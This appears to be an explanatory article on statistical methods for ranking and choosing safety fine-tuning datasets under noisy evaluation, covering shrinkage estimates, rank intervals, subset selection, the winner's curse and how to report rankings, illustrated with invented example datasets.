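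Helpfulness and harmlessness each have several aspects, which different tests measure. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data with others trained on harmlessness data. The helpfulness models did better on ordinary helpfulness tests, as expected, and also on the safety tests where the right response was to answer. The harmlessness models did better on adversarial helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. A team measuring helpfulness could therefore rank either kind of data higher, depending on its test.

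Data selection methods that tie on one measure can also differ greatly on others. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data chosen from a pool of about 300,000 examples, either at random or by methods that favoured surprising, high-quality or diverse examples. Methods that were statistically indistinguishable in task accuracy produced models with very different refusal rates, answer lengths and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs). Zeng and colleagues measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, because a method can improve one while worsening the other.

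Each change is expressed in units of the standard deviation between seeds, so readers can easily see whether it exceeds the noise. But with only three seeds per method, the estimate of that standard deviation is imprecise. Every run also used the same learning rate, so the differences might shrink or grow if each selection of data were trained with its own best settings.

The geometric argument about weights gives a team a simple way to handle two goals. Suppose the team from the invented example also measures how often each model helps with harmless requests, using the model trained at the learning rate that gave the most harmless answers for its dataset.

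| Dataset | Harmless answers | Help with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| J | 84 | 88 |
| K | 86 | 83 |
| L | 80 | 90 |

If w is the weight on harmless answers and 1 − w is the weight on helpfulness, J and L tie when 84w + 88(1 − w) = 80w + 90(1 − w), which gives w = 1/3. J and K tie at w = 5/7, or about 0.71. Even without noise, the best dataset therefore depends on w: it is L below 0.33, J between 0.33 and 0.71, and K above 0.71. To choose a dataset, the team only needs to agree on which of these ranges w falls in.

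### Reporting the disagreement

The clearest way to report such results is to give a separate ranking, with its own rank intervals, for each defensible choice. The next table does this for J, K and L, assuming 16 runs per average, a standard deviation of 2.0 points for each score, and independent errors.

| Question | Rank of J | Rank of K | Rank of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, shared learning rate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
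| Harmless answers, best learning rates | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Help with harmless requests, same rates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weight on harmless answers and help | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

Only the last row contains uncertainty that more runs could reduce. The first three rows are already settled, so the team has to decide which question it wants to answer. A single summary that gave J a range of 1–2 and K and L ranges of 1–3 would look like the result of a small experiment, and the team would probably waste compute training more models.

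Averaging scores across learning rates can also hide differences between sources. Over the three rates, K averages 83.0 and J 82.3, which looks like a near tie, although the two differ by at least 2 points at every rate. The average also depends on how many settings the team tried. Adding two more low rates at which J did well would put J ahead.

Social scientists call this kind of report a multiverse analysis. They repeat an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices and show all the results. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes one common display, the specification curve, which sorts the estimates by size and marks the choices behind each. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that existing displays make it hard to trace results to particular choices, and cites a political science analysis with 3.6 billion combinations. A data team will rarely have more than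 a handful of combinations, so a table is enough.

The rows should include only choices that somebody would defend. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) applied this rule to three well-known multiverse analyses that had seemed to show fragile results. One result remained fragile, another had seemed unstable only because of analyses that nobody could justify, and the verdict on the third reversed. By the same rule, the first row of the table for J, K and L should be removed if the final model's learning rate will certainly be tuned.

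Naggita and LaChance propose a standard document, the DValCard, for reporting the choices that stay fixed. It records the candidate data, the order of the processing steps, the valuation method, the learning algorithm, the performance measure, the evaluation data and the intended use, along with performance before and after acting on the values. In their example on handwritten digits, dropping the lowest-valued fifth of the data removed a disproportionate share of 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s and made the classifier less accurate, so they advise on the card against using those values to select data.

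## Choosing what to keep when ranks are uncertain

Even after a team has settled on its question, training settings and performance measure, it has to choose data using noisy scores. In the invented experiment with datasets A to F, four runs per dataset resolved only three of the fifteen pairs, but the team must still choose a mixture for its next model. How much the unresolved pairs matter depends on what the team is deciding.

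### Different decisions need different evidence

A team that wants a single dataset needs to know whether the top-ranked one is the best or close to it. The order further down does not matter, and a near tie at the top does little harm because either dataset will do. If the team instead wants to drop the worst dataset, only the bottom of the ranking matters, and if it wants to keep the best k, only the boundary between places k and k + 1 does.

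Dropping several datasets at once needs an extra check, because the effect of removing overlapping datasets together may differ from the sum of their leave-one-out values. A team considering dropping both E and F should first train a model without either.

To set mixture weights, a team needs to know the size of each source's effect, which ranks don't give. Suppose raising a source's weight by w improves utility by gw − cw²/2, where g is the initial gain per unit of weight and c measures how fast the gain diminishes. The best w is g/c. If the team's estimate of g is off by e, its weight is off by e/c and it loses e²/(2c) in utility. Small errors therefore do very little harm, even when they put two sources in the wrong order. But the team has to measure g by changing the weights slightly instead of removing the source.

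Treating an unresolved pair as a tie is a mistake in all these decisions. Datasets C and D are 0.4 points apart, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from −2.4 to 3.2, so either could be better by more than 2 points. To show that two datasets are within 1 point of each other, the team needs an interval entirely between −1 and 1. With a standard deviation of 2.0 between runs, that takes at least 31 runs per dataset, even if the measured gap is zero.

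### Shrinking the scores

The first step towards a decision is to turn each measured score into a better estimate of the true value. Assume that the true values come from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance T, and that a measured score y adds Gaussian noise with variance V. The expected true value, given the score, is

m + R × (y − m), where R = T/(T + V).

This is the *posterior mean*, and R is the reliability. The remaining variance of the true value is R × V. When a team estimates m and T from the same scores it is shrinking, the method is called *empirical Bayes*.

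In the example, m is about 3.5, V is 1.0 and R is 0.75. Shrinkage moves A from 6.0 to 5.4, B from 4.8 to 4.5, C from 4.1 to 3.9, D from 3.7 to 3.6, E from 1.8 to 2.2 and F from 0.5 to 1.2. The order stays the same because every score moves the same fraction of the way to the mean. Each value now has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the difference between two values has a standard deviation s of 1.23.

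The team can use these numbers to calculate the chance that its choice is right. The shrunk values of A and B differ by d = 0.9, so the chance that A is better is Φ(0.9/1.23), or 0.77. The same calculation gives a chance of 0.79 that F is worse than E.

It can also calculate the expected regret of following the shrunk scores:

s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × Φ(−d/s)],

where φ is the Gaussian density and Φ the cumulative distribution. Taking A over B has an expected regret of about 0.16 points, and dropping F instead of E about 0.15. Comparing A with the best of all the others raises the first figure to 0.22, and comparing F with the worst of all the others raises the second to 0.16. These amounts are small because the mistakes are usually small. If F turns out to be better than E, it is better by only 0.7 points on average.

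These calculations treat m and T as known, but six datasets give a poor estimate of the spread. A 95% interval for the variance of the scores allows any R from 0.37 to 0.96, which puts the shrunk value of F anywhere from 2.4 down to 0.6. Error in m adds more uncertainty. The decision is less sensitive to R than the estimates are. Across that range, the chance that F is worse than E stays between 71% and 82%, and the expected regret of dropping F instead of E stays between 0.14 and 0.16 points.

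### Unequal noise changes the order

If some datasets have more runs than others, R differs between them and shrinkage can reorder the table. For example, the team might compare A with two new datasets, G with one run and H with sixteen, where m is 3.5 and T is 3.0.

| Dataset | Runs | Measured score | Standard error | Shrunk score | Score ÷ standard error | Chance of being in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
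| G | 1 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 15% |
| A | 4 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 13% |
| H | 16 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 | under 0.1% |

G has the highest measured score, A has the highest shrunk score, and H has the strongest evidence that it helps at all. The last column gives the chance that a dataset's true value is in the top 5% of the population, which here means above 6.3. G leads on that measure because it has only one run, so its true value is uncertain enough that it could be very high. For the top 10%, A leads by 34% to 29%.

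None of these orders is correct for every purpose. *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (Kenney, 2019) matches common ranking rules to the losses they minimise. Ranking by posterior mean maximises the chosen group's expected total value. Ranking by *expected rank*, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other source is better, minimises the expected number of misordered pairs. Ranking by p-value tends to favour the sources with the most data, as it does with H.

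Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, select a top group by ranking units by their probability of belonging to it, which minimizes the number of misclassified units. They recommend expected rank for general use and the top-group probability when the main goal is to identify one extreme. Ranking by raw scores works badly when noise is unequal, because it pushes the noisiest units to both ends of the ranking.

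Ranking by the wrong criterion can miss many of the best datasets. In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2021) simulated a population in which 5% of units were far better than the rest and the noise varied from unit to unit. Ranking by the probability of being better than zero found 39% of those units, while ranking by the probability of being in the top 5% found 69%. A data team that wants the datasets that help most makes the same mistake if it ranks them by how confident it is that each one helps.

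When noise is equal across sources, the choice between these rules hardly matters. Gu and Koenker prove that the posterior mean and the top-group probability give the same order in that case. Even the best rule can perform poorly, though. When noise and true values vary equally (R = 0.5), slightly more than half of the units selected as the top 10% don't belong there. In simulations by Lin and colleagues with the same balance of signal and noise, the optimal ranking typically missed a unit's true position by about 23 percentile points, compared with 41 for a random order.

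### Grades instead of ranks

A team can also give close datasets the same grade. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, treat each pair as a bet. Putting two units in the right order earns λ, putting them in the wrong order costs 1, and declaring a tie earns nothing. If p is the probability that the proposed order is right, the bet is worth taking when λp exceeds 1 − p, or

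p > 1/(1 + λ).

They set λ to 0.25, so a pair needs 80% confidence.

Applying this rule to one pair at a time can produce contradictions. In the running example, A has an 88% probability of being better than C and a 92% probability of being better than D, so it should have a higher grade than either. But A ties with B (77%), and B ties with C (67%) and D (75%), so all four should have the same grade. Kline and colleagues therefore choose all the grades together, using an optimisation program to find the consistent set with the highest expected payoff.

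The best set of grades for the six datasets puts A alone at the top, B, C and D in the second grade, and E and F in the third. It places A above B, even though the probability that A is better is only 77%, because the gains from placing A above C and D outweigh the small expected loss from placing it above B. On average, these grades should misorder about 0.7 pairs out of fifteen, compared with 1.9 for the full ranking.

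Kline and colleagues used the method to grade 97 large American employers on racial discrimination, after an experiment that sent out about 84,000 fictitious job applications. Employers with the worst of three grades contacted white applicants an estimated 24% more often than Black applicants, compared with 3% for those with the best grade. Adding each firm's industry to the model gave four grades, with about 5% of pairs in the wrong order. A developer with dozens of safety datasets could use dataset type in the same way, by shrinking each score towards the average for its type, but six datasets are too few for this.

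### Certified, ruled out or undecided

A team that wants a guarantee without assuming anything about the population can sort its datasets into three groups: certified in the top K, certified outside it, and unresolved. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) do this for language models on Arena in *Low Rank for Rank*. They certify a model in the top K if its whole rank interval lies at or above place K, and outside the top K if the whole interval lies below place K. The remaining models are unresolved. The intervals are simultaneous, so all the certificates hold together at the stated confidence.

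With known noise, the rank intervals for datasets A to F were 1–4, 1–5, 1–6, 1–6, 2–6 and 3–6. A team that plans to keep five of the six can certify A and B as datasets to keep, but the other four are unresolved. If it plans to keep only two, it can certify only F as one to drop. If it plans to keep three, it can't certify any dataset to keep or to drop.

A team that only wants to find the worst dataset can use a less demanding method from the 1950s. Shanti Gupta's *subset selection* keeps every source whose score is within a margin of the top score, and guarantees that the resulting set contains the best source with a probability of at least P*. As Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, explain, the margin for k sources with equal, known Gaussian noise is d standard errors, where d solves

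∫ Φᵏ⁻¹(u + d) φ(u) du = P*.

The left side is the chance of keeping the best source when all k are equal, which is the hardest case.

For six datasets and 95% confidence, the margin d is 3.16 points. The lowest score is 0.5, so the rule keeps every dataset scoring up to 0.5 + 3.16 = 3.66 as a possible worst. Only E and F qualify, and D just misses at 3.7. If the team accounts for having estimated the noise from 24 runs, the margin rises to about 3.4 points and D qualifies too. Either set is smaller than the four datasets that could be the worst according to the rank intervals, because this method is designed only to find a set containing the worst dataset, not to order the others.

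The same idea applies when the results are wins instead of scores. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) presents a method for finding a set of algorithms that contains, with high confidence, the one most likely to win a comparison. A team could use this method if it recorded only which dataset did best on each test.

### Where to spend more runs

Gupta's method takes the data as given and lets the size of the set vary. Robert Bechhofer's *indifference-zone* method always selects one source and calculates the number of runs in advance. The team names δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of runs per source, as given by Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, is

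n = 2h²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and h depends on the number of sources and the confidence level. For six sources and 95% confidence, h is 2.23. With σ = 2.0, the team needs 10 runs per dataset if δ is 2 points and 40 if δ is 1 point. It then picks the dataset with the best average, or drops the one with the worst.

For a gap of 1.3 points, the formula gives 24 runs, whereas resolving that gap with simultaneous intervals took about 81. Bechhofer's method needs fewer because it only requires the choice to be right 95% of the time, even if the winning margin isn't statistically significant. If several datasets are within δ of the best, the method still guarantees a 95% chance of choosing one of them.

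Giving every dataset the same number of runs wastes many of them on A, which is very unlikely to be the worst. Sequential methods avoid this by removing candidates along the way. In Edward Paulson's version, adapted here to finding the worst dataset, the team adds one run at a time to each remaining candidate. After n runs each, it clears any dataset whose average is above the lowest by at least

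a/n − δ/2, where a = (2σ²/δ) × ln((k − 1)/α).

Here k is the number of datasets and α is the acceptable chance of error. With δ = 2 and α = 0.05, a is 18.4. If the averages did not change, A and B would be cleared after four runs, C and D after five, and E after nine. That makes 12 runs beyond the original 24, compared with 36 for Bechhofer's method. The averages will change, so the real saving could be larger or smaller.

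Before training more models, the team should estimate how much the results could improve its decision. Eight more runs, four each for E and F, would cut the expected regret of choosing between them from 0.15 points to about 0.10. Even knowing both values exactly would reduce it by only 0.15 points. Using the eight runs on A and B instead would clarify their order but barely affect the decision about which dataset to drop. If an expected gain of 0.04 points in safety isn't worth eight training runs, the team should drop F now.

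### The winner's curse

A dataset that ranks first has usually had some luck, so its measured score overstates its value. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and the same bias makes the lowest-ranked dataset look worse than it is. If all six datasets were equally good and the standard error were 1.0, the top score would be too high by 1.27 points on average. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual 95% interval no longer has 95% coverage for the winner. With six equal datasets, it would contain the winner's true value only 86% of the time.

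The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen dataset again and report only the new result. For F, the team would train four new models without it and average their results. The team wouldn't need to repeat the baseline to remove the selection bias, because the baseline didn't affect the choice of F.

If new runs are too expensive, the team can correct the original estimate using the method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. A could only have won by scoring above B's 4.8, so the method treats A's score as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with everything below 4.8 cut off. The corrected estimate is 5.8, the true value for which A's observed score of 6.0 would be the median of that truncated distribution. The corrected 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 7.9, compared with the usual 4.0 to 8.0.

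This correction becomes erratic when the top scores are close. If B had scored 5.9 instead of 4.8, the corrected estimate for A would be −0.8, which is implausible for the best dataset. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the intervals can become infinitely long when the best options are close together. Andrews and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid that combines the conditional interval with a wide interval valid for every candidate at once. The hybrid limits the interval's width, but its guarantee applies on average over the possible winners instead of separately for each one.

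Another approach adds deliberate randomness to the selection. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, report that their version chooses almost as well as taking the top k and gives shorter intervals than existing methods. The randomness has to be planned before the choice, so a team can't use this approach for an experiment in which it has already picked the top score.

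The shrunk value of A, 5.4, needs no further correction if the assumed population is right. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon on product experiments, makes the same point about Bayesian estimates, under the same condition. A data team with six datasets can't check that condition well, so fresh runs are better for any figure it plans to publish.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

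So far the team has had to drop something. If it can also keep everything, it needs to know how much a dataset must contribute to justify its place. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, study choices of this kind, where each unit has a known cost k. The best rule keeps a unit when its posterior mean exceeds k. Under the Gaussian model, that means keeping it when its measured score exceeds

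k + (V/T) × (k − m).

Suppose a safety dataset has to prevent at least 2 points of harmful answers to make up for its training cost and the needless refusals it causes. With V = 1.0, T = 3.05 and m = 3.5, the threshold for the measured score is 1.5. The team should therefore keep E, which scored 1.8, even though that is below 2, and drop F, which scored 0.5. Unlike a comparison between two datasets, this decision depends on the baseline, which is assumed here to be measured precisely.

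The rule treats a point of lost protection and a point of wasted cost as equally bad. A safety team may disagree. Call a dataset protective if its true value is above 2, and let p be the probability of that. If dropping a protective dataset is c times as bad as keeping one that isn't, dropping has the lower expected cost when pc < 1 − p, or

p < 1/(1 + c).

For F, p is 19%. If dropping a protective dataset is as bad as the opposite mistake, the cutoff is 50% and the team drops F. If it is four times as bad, the cutoff is 20% and the team still drops F, but only narrowly. If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10% and the team keeps F. Across these three cases, the shrunk value below which the team should drop a dataset falls from 2.0 to 1.3 to 0.9.

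This version counts every mistake of the same type equally, regardless of size. If F is protective, it probably exceeds 2 by only about half a point, so dropping it would be a small error. If the team weighs mistakes by their size, dropping F remains the better choice until a point of lost protection is about nine times as bad as a point of wasted cost. So the team should first decide whether it worries about losing any protective dataset or about losing a lot of protection.

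### Expected value or statistical significance

If the team has to drop either E or F, dropping F, which scored lower, is the better choice even though the experiment did not show a significant difference between them. Following the scores has an expected regret of 0.15 points, compared with 0.64 for a coin toss. The scores are weak evidence, but the team has nothing better. Gu and Koenker cite a 1950 proof by Raghu Raj Bahadur that, when noise is equal and the choice must depend only on the scores, it is best to take the source with the highest average. Testing for equality first, and spreading the choice over several sources if the test does not reject it, is never better and sometimes worse.

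There is more reason to require statistical significance when doing nothing is an option. Keeping all six datasets may do little harm, while dropping one could remove a protection that the test prompts don't measure. The expected-value calculation also relies on a model of the population, and a wrong model can lead to bad selections. Chen and colleagues offer a way to estimate how well a selection rule performs without assuming that model is correct, but its guarantees apply to large numbers of units, far more than six.

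A published claim should also meet a higher standard of evidence than a private choice. A team that wrongly drops F loses a fraction of a point and can put the dataset back, but if it publishes that F is useless, other developers may leave F out of mixtures where it would have helped. A strict threshold with a fixed number of comparisons also makes it harder for a vendor or researcher with a stake in the result to repeat an experiment until their preferred dataset comes first.

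Acting on expected value is therefore the better default when the team has to make a choice and can reverse it later. The team should require a statistically significant difference, or at least apply the unequal-cost rule, before it removes protection it could easily keep or tells others that one dataset is better than another.

### What a published ranking should report

Readers will use the same ranking for different decisions, so the authors should publish enough for others to redo the calculations. For the running example, the central table could look like this:

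| Dataset | Measured value | Shrunk value | 95% rank interval | Chance of being the worst | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1–4 | under 1% | 1 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1–5 | under 1% | 2 |
| C | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1–6 | under 1% | 2 |
| D | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1–6 | 1% | 2 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2–6 | 21% | 3 |
| F | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3–6 | 77% | 3 |

The chances in this table depend on the assumption that the six datasets come from one Gaussian population, but the rank intervals hold whatever the true values are. A reader who rejects that assumption can still use everything except the shrunk values, the chances and the grades.

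The table also needs some information alongside it:

- The action that the scores describe, such as removing one dataset from the full mixture, and the model, training settings and test.
- The score of every training run with its seed, so that readers can calculate standard errors and correlations themselves.
- The estimated reliability, with its own interval. Here it is 0.75, with a range of 0.37 to 0.96.
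- The number of datasets, tests and scoring methods that the team tried, including any it left out of the table.
- A fresh estimate for any dataset that the authors single out as best or worst.

Lin and colleagues advise always publishing a measure of how well a ranking performs, since even an optimal ranking can perform poorly. In their ranking of 3,173 American dialysis centres by death rate, some centres placed in the worst tenth had only a 45% chance of truly being in the worst fifth. For the six safety datasets, the expected number of misordered pairs would be a suitable measure.
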